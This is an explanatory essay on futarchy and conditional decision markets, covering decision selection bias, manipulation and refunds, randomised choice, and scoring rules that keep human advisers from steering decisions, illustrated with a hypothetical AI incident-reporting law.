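Under futarchy, a country would choose its policies this way. In Hanson's proposal, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, called GDP+, and independent agencies would later measure it. The representatives might start with GDP and add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, though critics doubt that any formula can capture everything people value. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on what GDP+ would be with the policy and without it. If the price with the policy was clearly higher, the policy would become law.

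Under the rules Hanson sketches, anyone could pay $100,000 to propose a policy and would get back ten times that if the market approved it. "Clearly higher" might mean a price difference of at least twice the gap between buying and selling offers in each of two consecutive weeks. Courts would reject policies that violated constitutional rights or interfered with the welfare measure.

A second market could veto a policy if its traders expect the policy to lower welfare under the definition that representatives will use a year later. This protects against mistakes in the current formula. If a bad policy looks good only because the formula leaves something out, traders can bet that representatives will correct the formula. A single sports stadium would be too small to affect GDP+, so the market would instead approve a general rule for stadiums, perhaps based on regional welfare.

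Futarchy's markets and OldTek's are binding because a rule turns their prices into decisions. The Policy Analysis Market would have been advisory, leaving officials free to ignore it. Advisory markets are easier to try and let officials use knowledge that traders lack, but the use of that knowledge can distort prices. If a board knows something traders don't, its choice will reveal some of that knowledge, so traders will allow for what the choice reveals as well as what it causes. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recalls that he considered this problem from the start, and its seriousness is still disputed. He suggests letting insiders trade or making the market binding, with a short, fixed time for the decision in either case.

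An advisory market can also become hard to ignore. According to GiveWell, Hanson expected that if the chief-executive markets proved accurate, shareholders might sue boards that disregarded them.

### Hanson's arguments and replies

Hanson argues that democracies often adopt harmful policies because voters don't know what experts know, while speculative markets reward people for finding and using such knowledge. Betting markets beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. But these were ordinary forecasts that could be checked fairly soon, and none estimated a national policy's effects over decades.

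Hanson also argues from consistency. Economists already recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher GDP. A convincing study should convince traders too, and if traders disagree, they probably have good reasons. The argument is plausible only if traders judge such studies at least as well as economists do, and Hanson knew of no research directly comparing market estimates with academic ones.

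Hanson presents futarchy as an engineering idea that deserves prototypes but is not ready for a national constitution. In his view, an engineer will happily work on a concept with a 5% chance of success if success would be worth 30 times the cost of trying. That is a good argument for small trials. But in *My Best Idea*, written thirty years after the first proposal, Hanson (2026) says that trials have begun only in the last few years. He blames the delay on the politics of decision-making inside organisations.

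Critics worry that futarchy would give the rich more power. Hanson replies that rich traders who bet on what they want to be true will lose money to people who know more, and that the government could limit how much anyone bets. A rich trader could also profit by correctly predicting that a policy would raise national welfare, even if it hurt the rich. A commenter on BoltonBailey's post gave the counterexample of a 100% tax on wealth above $100 million. The richest traders would gain nothing by betting correctly on that policy, because the tax would take their winnings. BoltonBailey accepted the logic but noted that a defender could keep tax policy out of futarchy.

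Someone who wants a policy adopted might try to push up its price. Hanson says that other traders would bet against anyone they suspected of doing this, and that the easy profits would attract better-informed people. Manipulation might sometimes succeed because traders underestimated how much the manipulator wanted the policy, but at other times they would overestimate it, so prices should not be biased on average. Experiments have since tested this claim.

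Refunds weaken the argument, as BoltonBailey points out. Someone who wants B can bet heavily against A until A looks worse. If that works, the organisation chooses B and the manipulator gets the money back. The combinatorial market doesn't remove this loophole, because a manipulator can build the same refundable bet from the four contracts.

Bets on a welfare measure that covers the indefinite future would never finish paying out. Hanson suggests counting the next twenty years and then adding the official estimate of welfare at that time. Long-run bets could then pay out, but they would depend on what later officials believe, much as self-resolving markets depend on later forecasters. Bets also can't pay out if everyone is dead, so Hanson suggests that the welfare measure include estimates of the risks of destruction that the country has already run and survived. Someone would still have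 to make those estimates, and nobody could check them against an outcome.

### Pricing the reporting law

The forecaster in the reporting example put the chances of the three choices at 40%, 35% and 25%. If traders shared all her views, six contracts on a serious AI incident would have these prices:

| | Incident | No incident | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require | 1.6¢ | 38.4¢ | 4% |
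| Voluntary | 2.1¢ | 32.9¢ | 6% |
| Nothing | 1.75¢ | 23.25¢ | 7% |

In an advisory market, Congress would see the last column and weigh it against the risk of losing the country's lead in AI. Small pricing errors could mislead Congress. If the first contract cost 2.1 cents instead of 1.6, and the "no incident" contract cost half a cent less, the law would appear to carry a 5.25% risk, and the voluntary option would look slightly safer.

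Under futarchy, Congress would decide only how bad each outcome is. Using the earlier losses of 100 for an incident and 10 for losing the lead, an agency could score the country from 0 (both happen) to 1 (neither does). Called-off contracts on that score would cost 93.6 cents for the law, 92.5 for the voluntary option and 91.8 for doing nothing. The law would take effect if its 1.1-cent advantage over the voluntary option counted as clear.

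As the law moved ahead, traders would lose interest in the other options. Suppose a trader notices that the contract for the voluntary option is 2 cents too cheap. If that option has a 35% chance of being adopted, she can expect to make $7 by buying 1,000 contracts, but if its chance falls to 1%, she can expect only 20 cents. Hanson accepts that supporters of unlikely proposals earn little and suggests they try their ideas on a smaller scale first.

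The long wait is a bigger problem. Suppose the market opens at the start of 2027 and pays out four years later. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone knows the law will pass. A trader who puts the risk of an incident at 4% expects a "no incident" contract to be worth 96 cents in 2031. If she can earn 4% a year from bonds, she shouldn't pay more than 82 cents for it now, since that would grow to about 96 cents in bonds. The market's estimate of the risk could therefore rise to 18% before she had a reason to correct it. The three options differ by only 3 points. Their ranking would stay the same if all three prices were wrong by the same amount, but the errors may differ.

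Hanson's solution is to split an asset that earns a return, such as an inflation-indexed bond or a share in an index fund, instead of a dollar. The trader's money then keeps growing while she waits, so she can pay up to 96% of a bond for the contract. This works for people who would otherwise hold bonds. If the bond earns 4% a year, a professional investor who expects to earn 10% elsewhere would still pay only about 77% of a bond. She could pay more if she expected to sell early, but she would then be betting on what later traders will think, not on whether an incident occurs.

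## Do conditional prices show what an action would cause?

Even if every price in the reporting-law market matched the true conditional probability, the prices could mislead Congress. They would show how likely serious incidents are when the government requires reporting, which can be very different from the law's effect on that risk.

Suppose the next few years' AI models are equally likely to be dangerous or tame. Without a reporting law, the chance of a serious incident is 10% if they are dangerous and 2% if they are tame. The law would halve both figures. But Congress will learn more about the models before it votes, and there is an 80% chance it will pass the law if they are dangerous and a 20% chance if they are tame.

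If Congress passes the law, there is an 80% chance that the models are dangerous, and the risk of an incident is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. If it doesn't, the chance that they are dangerous is only 20%, and the risk of an incident is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

| Chance of a serious incident | Law | No law |
|---|---|---|
| Given what Congress chooses | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| If someone imposed the choice, whatever the models are like | 3% | 6% |

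Well-informed traders would base their prices on the first row. Anyone who took those prices as advice would conclude that the law is slightly harmful, although it halves the risk.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(incident | law) and the second as P(incident | do(law)), where "do" means that someone imposes the law from outside. A decision-maker needs the second. In a 2002 talk, Hanson listed the gap between them, called decision selection bias, as a potential problem with conditional markets.

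### An election that makes no difference

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows that the problem can arise even when everyone agrees that a choice has no effect. In its example, Hillary Clinton is running for president against Jeb Bush, and voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The example has seven equally likely scenarios. Kim may lose power to a rebel, but the election doesn't affect whether Kim attacks in any of the scenarios.

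| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 cases, 1 attack | 2 cases, 1 attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 case, no attack | 2 cases, no attack |

If someone imposed either president on the country, the chance of an attack would be two in seven. But Clinton wins in three cases, one of which ends in an attack, so the market's estimate of the risk under Clinton would be one in three. Bush wins in four cases, one of which ends in an attack, so the estimate under Bush would be one in four. Bush looks safer only because the rebels' success makes both peace and a Bush victory more likely. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

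One reader objected that the difference disappears if everyone learns Kim's fate before the election. The market would then show a risk of one in two under either candidate if Kim had survived, and zero under either if he hadn't. Anders_H replied that the problem is with earlier prices, set when traders know that news about Kim will arrive before the vote.

Real conditional markets are open to the same doubt. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a play-money market from 2022 on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders probably expected NATO and Russian planes to clash and the fighting to escalate. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and might soon send tanks. The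 two prices can't show how much of the difference comes from the effects of the no-fly zone and how much from what declaring it would reveal about NATO's leaders.

The outcome can even cause the action. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives an example in which the action is a law about dress and the outcome is high sales of Crocs shoes. If the president will sign the law only after early signs that sales are booming, its passage will predict high sales without causing them.

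### Two coins

In all these examples someone other than the traders makes the choice. Dynomight devised a game to show that the bias persists under futarchy, even though the prices determine the choice and perhaps nothing else can influence it.

*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 if the organiser flips it and it lands heads. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals which way coin B always lands. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

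Anyone who wants heads and doesn't know the secret should flip coin A. But a trader who buys a contract on coin B before the secret comes out can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and she will collect $1. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and she will get her money back. She should therefore be willing to pay nearly $1 for the contract, even though she thinks B is slightly less likely than A to land heads.

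She should pay a little less than $1 because other traders may blunder and leave the wrong coin with the higher price. Suppose this happens with probability a, whichever kind of coin B is. Then B gets flipped and lands heads with probability 0.59(1 − a), and gets flipped and lands tails with probability 0.41a. The fair price of the contract is therefore

0.59(1 − a) / (0.59(1 − a) + 0.41a)

If traders make the wrong final choice one time in ten, B's price is 93 cents. It falls to 59 cents only if they do no better than chance. B costs more than A if they choose correctly more than about 51% of the time.

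Bolton Bailey, who had recommended combinatorial markets on Manifold, ran the game there with play money. Coin B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to *Experiments with Futarchy*, a post from Manifold's newsletter. That price fits a blunder rate of about 14% under the formula. Another user added derivative markets meant to correct the price, but the large gap between the coins remained. The prices were right once the organiser had revealed the secret.

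So the decision was good even though the early prices were badly wrong. Choosing after the secret was revealed gave a 59% chance of flipping a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of falling back on coin A, which made the overall chance of heads about 84%. Anyone who had trusted the early prices and flipped B immediately would have had only a 59% chance of heads.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that the bias lasts to the end. Every day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals the secret, and any other number does nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after traders learn the secret. If B leads, and traders make no mistakes once they know the secret, its fair price is 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 74 cents. This price keeps B in the lead, so if the market closes before traders learn the secret,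 the organiser flips the worse coin.

That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, because the two coins are almost equally likely to land heads, but the loss could be much larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its price would still be 62 cents, and the organiser would flip it instead of the 60% coin when the market closed early.

According to Manifold's newsletter, the test is artificial because in real decisions nobody knows the exact odds, and an option's true nature isn't usually revealed on schedule before the market closes. The first objection is weak, since the bias requires only uncertainty about one option and a good chance of learning more. The second is stronger, because there is no bias if nothing is revealed. The newsletter also describes a rock paper scissors match in which Manifold used traders' prices to choose its moves against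 a user called Tumbles. Manifold won 4–3, but random moves would win such a match half the time.

### Price, information, decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin games produce biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But he attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. If no information can arrive in that interval, the decision can't reveal anything the price doesn't already reflect.

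This would fix the reporting example. Suppose Congress published everything it knew about the models and then voted immediately. If the models were dangerous, traders would put the risk at 5% with the law and 10% without it. If the models were fairly safe, traders would put the risk at 1% with the law and 2% without it. In either case, the prices would show that the law halves the risk.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests two other ways to close the gap, besides letting insiders trade and fixing a short time for the decision. Decision-makers can publish what they know, and the organisation can pay extra for information shortly before it starts measuring prices, so that the news comes out in time.

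When an organisation doesn't know when it will need to decide, Hanson would open a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as a third option. In the coin game, if the organiser were sure to learn the secret later, a contract on waiting would be worth about 84 cents, against 60 for A and 59 for B. Traders would then correctly recommend waiting.

Hanson also argues that the bias seldom reverses a decision. In one example, a company's board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, and it chooses the better option. Traders know only that the two values, plotted as a point on a graph, lie somewhere within an oval. On average, the company would be worth more without the executive. But the board keeps the executive only when the company would be worth a lot with them, so the "keep" price is higher than the "dismiss" price. Hanson chose that oval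 as a worst case, tried others with different correlations, and concluded that the problem is rare.

The example exaggerates the bias in one way, because no board could know the exact values. But the share of ovals that cause trouble is little evidence of the share of real decisions that do. One commenter asked whether the conclusion assumes that nobody designs proposals to exploit the bias. Under futarchy, people would have a reason to design such proposals.

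Legislatures would also find Hanson's precautions hard to follow. The reporting market depends on whether a law is in force on 1 January 2028. If it opened at the start of 2027, Congress would have a year to act on hearings, leaks and test results that came after the first prices.

### Do prices mislead only about the options nobody takes?

Some defenders of futarchy think the bias is mostly harmless, even when new information will arrive before the decision. Suppose a hospital uses conditional markets to choose a cancer patient's treatment, and there is a 1% chance that the next scans will show that amputating the left leg is best. Traders would price the amputation contract highly, because the hospital will probably amputate only if the scans support it, and they get their money back otherwise. But if the price rose enough that the hospital was about to amputate without the scans, the same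 traders would rush to sell. On this view, the price of an unlikely option can be far too high, but traders won't push an option's price above all the others unless they believe that option is best.

The second coin game is a counterexample. Suppose both coins cost 60 cents and a trader can put B in the lead by paying 61 cents for it. If the market closes before the secret comes out, the organiser will flip B, and the trader will lose 2 cents on average. If the secret comes out first, she has a 59% chance of making 39 cents and will otherwise get a refund. Her expected profit is over 10 cents, so she will push B into first place even though she believes A is better.

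The defence therefore works only in the last moments before a decision, when no more news can arrive, which is the situation Hanson recommends creating. Even then, the price of a losing option may be very wrong, because everyone who holds it expects a refund. This matters little to an organisation that just picks the option with the highest price, but a Congress weighing the law's effect on incidents against the risk of losing the country's lead in AI needs to know how large that effect is.

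### The bronze bull

In January 2026 a critic went further, arguing that Hanson's precautions would fail because traders can create the bias themselves. For example, a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, as a monument to prosperity, might do the country slightly more harm than good. But if traders believed that a country builds such things only in good times, they would expect national welfare to be higher with the bull than without it, and under futarchy the country would build it.

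To put numbers on this, suppose a welfare index will be 0.8 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that the bull lowers it by 0.1. The country approves the bull 70% of the time when good times are coming and 30% of the time when bad times are. Expected welfare is then

- with the bull: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.55
- without it: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

The price with the bull is 0.1 higher than the price without it, although the bull does 0.1 of damage. The same reasoning can defeat a good policy. A stimulus package might help in a recession, but if traders take its approval as a sign that a recession is coming, the price with the package will be lower than the price without it.

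The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the 70% and 30%. The critic's mathematical appendix assumes that approval is correlated with good times and doesn't show how trading would produce that correlation. Under futarchy, the correlation is hard to sustain. If prices always favoured the bull, the country would build it in good times and bad, so approval would give no information about which was coming. The bull would then look 0.1 worse than no bull, and the country would reject it. To sustain the correlation, prices would have to favour the bull only when traders had good news. But by the time the market closed, that news would have raised both prices, with and without the bull, and approval would add no further information.

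The critic answers that the belief could sustain itself, in what economists call a sunspot equilibrium. If everyone expects the country to approve the bull, bets on welfare without it will almost certainly be refunded. Traders can then price those contracts at 0.30, as though rejection meant disaster, with almost no risk of losing money if they are wrong. The belief would also be convenient for a trader with private news about the economy, who could bet only in the market that her news makes more likely to count, instead of tying up money in both.

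A rich enough trader could break this belief if she knew as much as everyone else. Since good and bad times are equally likely, welfare would average 0.55 without the bull and 0.45 with it. She could buy "no bull" contracts until they cost slightly more than 0.45. The country would then reject the bull, and her contracts would be worth 0.55 on average. But she would need to be sure that the sellers didn't know of bad news she had missed, and she can't be sure if many traders each hold a little private information.

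The critic is therefore right that the danger is greatest when knowledge is scattered, which is also when a market should be most useful. But the model doesn't support the stronger claim that futarchy would normally choose worse policies than a government that considered only their effects. The field evidence doesn't settle the question either. It consists of some poorly calibrated markets at Ford, and selection bias may or may not explain the poor calibration.

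The critic makes an exception for cryptocurrency projects. A token's value may depend mostly on confidence, so if people see the bull as a sign of strength, building it could cause the price to rise. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* does not make this exception. It argues that comparing prices is reliable only when they track a proposal's causal effect on the token, and warns that proposers can deliberately prevent this.

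### Choosing at random

A decision market can remove confounders as medical researchers do, by making some decisions at random. In 2006 Hanson suggested that a decision-maker could roll two dice and, if both came up one, flip a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders would bet on what would happen if the coin decided. A coin flip can't depend on how dangerous AI models are, so in the reporting example these prices would show the true effects, 3% with the law and 6% without it.

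One time in 72, however, the country would change a policy it had good reason to keep. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson considers it much less harmful to cancel some changes at random than to impose them at random, and proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept. That should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

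Whether this works depends on what people bet on. In the reporting example, Congress passes the law half the time, so a lottery would block it 2.5% of the time. If traders bet simply on "no law", the lottery would move the price only from 3.6% to 3.8%, because it accounts for few of the cases in which there is no law. Traders could instead bet separately on what happens if Congress passes the law and the lottery blocks it. The risk in that case is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, twice the 4.2% when the law takes effect. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the random rejection, and these figures suggest that it would.

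Random rejection also does not help good proposals that look bad. If prices wrongly indicate that the law is harmful, as they did at the start, a futarchy will reject it and it will never enter the lottery. The critic adds that what counts as "accept" or "reject" depends on what people regard as normal, since rejecting a stimulus package during a slump is also a bold policy.

The critic's main objections to randomising are about incentives. One is that mixing a little randomness into ordinary decisions hardly helps. This is correct, for the same reason as in the "no law" market. If the country decided 5% of cases by coin flip, the bull's advantage would shrink only from 0.10 to 0.09, and the country would have to decide more than half of them this way before the bull lost.

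If a market's bets count only when the choice was random, its prices can still show what an action would cause, even when officials use them for ordinary decisions. The critic's other objection is that traders will take this use into account, so the prices will no longer show the action's effect. But if officials decide 99 cases out of 100 and the operator refunds the bets in those cases, traders have no reason to care what the officials decide in them.

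However, rare settlement makes it cheaper to manipulate prices. The critic imagines two companies, Pork and a better rival, competing for a government contract. Bets settle only in the 1% of cases when officials choose at random. In the other 99%, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. If Pork bids up its own price, it wins the contract this way in about 79% of cases (0.99 × 0.8). It loses its stake only when officials pick it at random, 0.5% of the time. By the critic's calculation, Pork could stake about 160 times the value of the contract (0.792/0.005) and still expect to break even.

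That figure depends on some questionable assumptions. Officials who follow the higher price 80% of the time will pick Pork in the other 20% even if it doesn't manipulate the price, so manipulation raises its chance of being picked by only 59 percentage points, not 79, which lowers the multiple to about 119. The calculation also ignores interest. If Pork's money is tied up in the market for a year and could have earned 4% elsewhere, the multiple falls to about 13, although Hanson's proposal to bet with bonds instead of cash would remove most of that cost. On the other hand, Pork wouldn't lose its whole stake if it were chosen at random, because its contracts would still be worth something.

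The exact multiple therefore means little, but the imbalance is real. A trader who knows that the rival is better is also paid only when the choice is random. With separate contracts for each combination of events, she could bet on the random cases alone for less than a cent per dollar of payout. She then wouldn't have to tie up much money, but Pork could use the same contracts.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

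Philosophers have a long-running dispute that closely resembles this one. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the action with the best effects. According to evidential decision theory, they should choose the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that they choose it. In the election example, voters who follow the causal theory will be indifferent between the candidates, while those who follow the evidential theory will pick Bush. Futarchy takes the option with the highest conditional price, so Anders_H and other critics say it follows evidential decision theory.

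If they are right, futarchy inherits the problems of evidential decision theory. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) recounts the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that the theory recommends managing the news. A country would be managing the news if it built a bronze bull because approval would be a sign of prosperity.

Evidential decision theory also has defenders, who often point to Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes because their contents are already fixed. But people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000. Prices in a decision market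 would reflect those averages, so choosing the option with the higher price would mean taking only the closed box.

Isaacs and Levinstein side with Lewis against the evidential theory, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows what is wrong with it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box. The inventor of the bronze bull example says the puzzle doesn't matter here, because governments should choose policies for their effects regardless of how many boxes a person should take. That seems right for a reporting law, since Congress shouldn't reject one that halves the risk of an incident merely because rejection would be a sign that AI models are safe.

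But the two theories often agree in practice. Someone who already knows everything influencing her choice learns nothing more about the world by making it, so the action that would be the best news is also the one with the best effects. Hanson's precautions are meant to put a market in the same position by getting all the relevant information into the price before anyone decides. The theories would still disagree in cases like Newcomb's, where somebody has already acted on a hidden prediction of the choice.

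### Which set-ups escape the problem?

Anders_H and Hanson agree on one solution, in which the governing body commits to following the prices, fixes the closing date in advance and refunds all bets on the options it doesn't choose. Anders_H pointed out that this lets the body pursue only one measure of success, because it can't promise to follow two markets whose prices may point to different options. A reader replied that the measure can be as complicated as anyone likes. The solution also requires that no important news arrive between the last trades and the decision, which is harder to ensure.

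Randomised experiments avoid the problem completely, and Dynomight suggests using them when a funder has many similar decisions to make. The funder would collect proposals for 100 expensive trials and open a market on the result of each. It would then run five chosen at random and pay the traders who had predicted their results correctly. It would cancel the bets on the other 95, but could use those markets' prices to pick ten more trials to run. Because only the five random trials would settle bets, traders would not need to consider why the funder had chosen a trial.

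Randomization can be limited to options that look bad. Dynomight's example is a blog that lets banned commenters appeal. If the blogger reads only the appeals that traders give at least a 25% chance of success, people who think an appeal is overpriced have little reason to bet against it. If they are right, the price will probably fall below 25%, the appeal will go unread, and they will just get their money back. Instead, the blogger could read every appeal priced at 25% or more and a random one in ten of the rest, multiplying the bets on those by ten. A trader's expected winnings are then the same whether the price ends above or below 25%, so she can bet on what she believes.

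Some randomness of this kind is unavoidable if the operator refunds every bet on an option whose price ends too low. Suppose two traders agree about what happens when the price ends high enough but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They expect the same payment under any payout formula, so they will pay the same price even though they disagree about how good the option is. Scoring rules have a similar problem. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always taking the highest forecast can reward dishonest reports whatever the scoring rule, while choosing partly at random can reward honest ones. But the organisation must then sometimes take an option that looks worse, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid.

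Sometimes events supply the randomness. Hanson has proposed markets on the effects of electing a president, with trades that count only if the vote is nearly tied, since luck then largely determines the winner. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a close result can have effects of its own. If one candidate tends to dispute elections, a narrow win for the other might lead to riots, and the market's estimate of the effects of electing the winner would wrongly include them.

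Careful timing removes only part of the bias. If traders bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on whether it fires its chief executive next month, the timing rules out a falling share price as the cause of the firing. But suppose a billionaire who hates the chief executive has just bought the company and may want to ruin it. The firing would then be a sign that the billionaire does want to ruin it, so traders would expect a lower share price if it happened, making a bad chief executive look valuable.

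Traders can also bet separately on each state of a confounder. In the election example, the risk under Clinton is one in two if Kim stays in power and zero if he doesn't. Weighting these risks by the chance of each state gives 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7, the correct answer. But the number of markets doubles with every yes-or-no confounder, so ten confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate. Anders_H adds that people may disagree about what the confounders are, and Dynomight thinks controlling for all the right variables is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

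None of these designs fits a single federal reporting law very well. Congress won't pass laws by lottery, and it rarely votes on a fixed date with all its evidence public. It could, however, phase the law in and choose by lottery which developers must start reporting first. Traders could then bet on how the early group's safety record would compare with that of the others, and those prices would estimate the law's effect. The estimate would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and it would miss any benefit that one company's reports brought to the rest.

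## Can an adviser gain by steering the decision?

The traders in the coin games and the election example misled people without lying, but forecasters can also lie. If a government scores forecasts only for the option it takes, it will never catch a lie about an option it rejects. If an adviser's lie causes the rejection, she has changed the decision without lowering her score, and may even have raised it.

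### Steering towards the predictable option

Othman and Sandholm published an example of this in 2010, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A decision-maker has two possible actions. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 25%. She asks an expert, who knows both figures, to forecast each action's chance of success. She then takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the expert by the logarithmic score. The score here leaves out the minus sign used earlier, so higher is better.

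If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, which has a 50% chance of success, and the expert's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the expert instead claims that the better action has only a 20% chance. The decision-maker then takes the worse action, for which the expert honestly reported 25%, so the 20% claim is never tested. The expert's expected score is now 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie halves the chance of success but raises the expert's expected score.

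The expert gains because a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss, and ordinary proper scoring rules pay more, on average, for honest forecasts of predictable events. The same temptation exists in the reporting example. Suppose the government adds up an adviser's logarithmic scores on two questions, whether a serious AI incident occurs and whether the country loses its lead in AI. If she believes her own figures, these are the scores she can expect for honest forecasts:

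| | Require | Voluntary | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident question | −0.168 | −0.227 | −0.254 |
| Lead question | −0.611 | −0.527 | −0.500 |
| Total | −0.779 | −0.754 | −0.754 |

If the adviser were scored only on incidents, her interests would match the government's, because the safest option is also the most predictable. But the law makes it harder to predict who will lead in AI, so she would score better overall without it. To steer the government away from the law, she only has to say that the risk of an incident under it is 5.5% instead of 4%. That raises the law's expected loss from 7.0 to 8.5, above the 8.2 for the voluntary option. If the government then chooses the voluntary option, she gains 0.025 points and the country's risk of an incident rises from 4% to 6%.

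Othman and Sandholm proved that when a decision-maker consults one expert and always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can prevent the expert from gaining by steering the decision. A symmetric rule pays as much for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting success. They required only that the decision-maker end up with the best action, that the expert do strictly better by being honest about that action, and that lying about the others bring no gain. Later researchers have tried to avoid this result by relaxing the conditions of the proof.

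Traders in a decision market have a different reason to lie. They earn money by correcting a price, so they want the decision-maker to take the option whose price was most wrong. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows solar's chance is only one in three. If she says so, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she didn't correct wind's price. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar and cancel the bets on wind. She can then expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the forecast for solar.

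### Taking every option with some probability

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore honesty by having the decision-maker choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being taken, and the decision-maker divides each forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had. If option a has probability φ(a) and a forecast about it has expected score s(a), the total expected score is

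Σ φ(a) × s(a)/φ(a) = Σ s(a)

Because the probabilities cancel, a forecaster's expected payment is the same as if the decision-maker tried every option and scored each forecast. She therefore gains nothing by changing how likely each option is to be chosen.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest expert can now expect a score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, while an expert who claims 20% for the better action can expect −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479. The lie still changes the likely choice, but in the rare cases when the decision-maker takes the better action anyway, the penalty for lying is 100 times the usual one.

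Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. They will prepare equally for all of them if every question has some chance of being marked and the less likely ones are worth proportionally more.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* adapts the method to ordinary trading. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, a contract on it pays $100 instead of $1 when the option is chosen and the predicted outcome occurs. A trader who thinks that outcome is 50% likely under the option values the contract at 50 cents, since 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 = $0.50. But 99 times out of 100 the option won't be chosen, and she will lose the 50 cents she paid whether or not her forecast was right. That would put off anyone who dislikes risk, but the proofs assume that traders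 care only about their average winnings.

The sponsor also takes on more risk. With the $10,000 logarithmic market maker described earlier, a market on one yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50% can cost the sponsor at most about $6,900. If the option has a 1% chance of being selected and is selected, the maximum is about $693,000. The average cost stays the same, but the possible loss grows without limit as the option's probability of selection approaches zero.

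Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters in a decision market have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the random choice could select any option, including one that would be disastrous. Forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, but they must believe that the decision-maker will follow through on the random choice. The incentive applies to each forecast considered separately, so someone who plans to trade again might still mislead other traders now and profit later by correcting them.

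### Paying for results

A decision-maker who doesn't want to gamble can use an asymmetric scoring rule that rewards the expert more when things go well. When outcomes are simply good or bad, one such rule gives the expert 1 point for a good outcome and subtracts the Brier penalty either way. An honest expert who thinks an action's chance of success is q can then expect a score of q². In Othman and Sandholm's example, that is 0.25 for the better action and 0.06 for the worse one, so the expert no longer gains by steering the decision towards the worse one.

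In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will happen, and a decision-maker who follows the recommendation. They show that payment schemes that never reward a bad recommendation or a dishonest prediction all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's success. If the shares are sold at a range of prices, the number the expert buys reveals how well she expects things to go.

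The government in the reporting example could sell the adviser shares that each pay $1 times its final 0-to-1 score for the country. She expects that score to be about 0.936 with the law, 0.925 with the voluntary option and 0.918 with neither. Suppose the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If she recommends the law, she should buy 93 shares, because the 94th would cost more than she expects it to pay. Her expected profit is then about $43.40, compared with $42.40 if she recommends the voluntary option and $41.70 if she recommends doing nothing, so she recommends the law.

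The government learns from the 93 shares only that she expects a score of about 0.93 or 0.94. She would buy the same number if she expected a 5% risk of an incident and a 20% risk of losing the lead, instead of 4% and 30%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this can't be fixed, because any extra reward for predicting the details correctly would give her a reason to recommend an option whose details are easy to predict.

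The incentive in this example is also weak, since the best recommendation earns the expert only about $1 more than the second best, and most of her pay depends on luck. The government also has to reduce everything it values to one number before anyone gives advice, which Hudson considers a serious obstacle. If the choice could change what the government values, or how honestly it reports the results, the expert would also have a reason to cause those changes.

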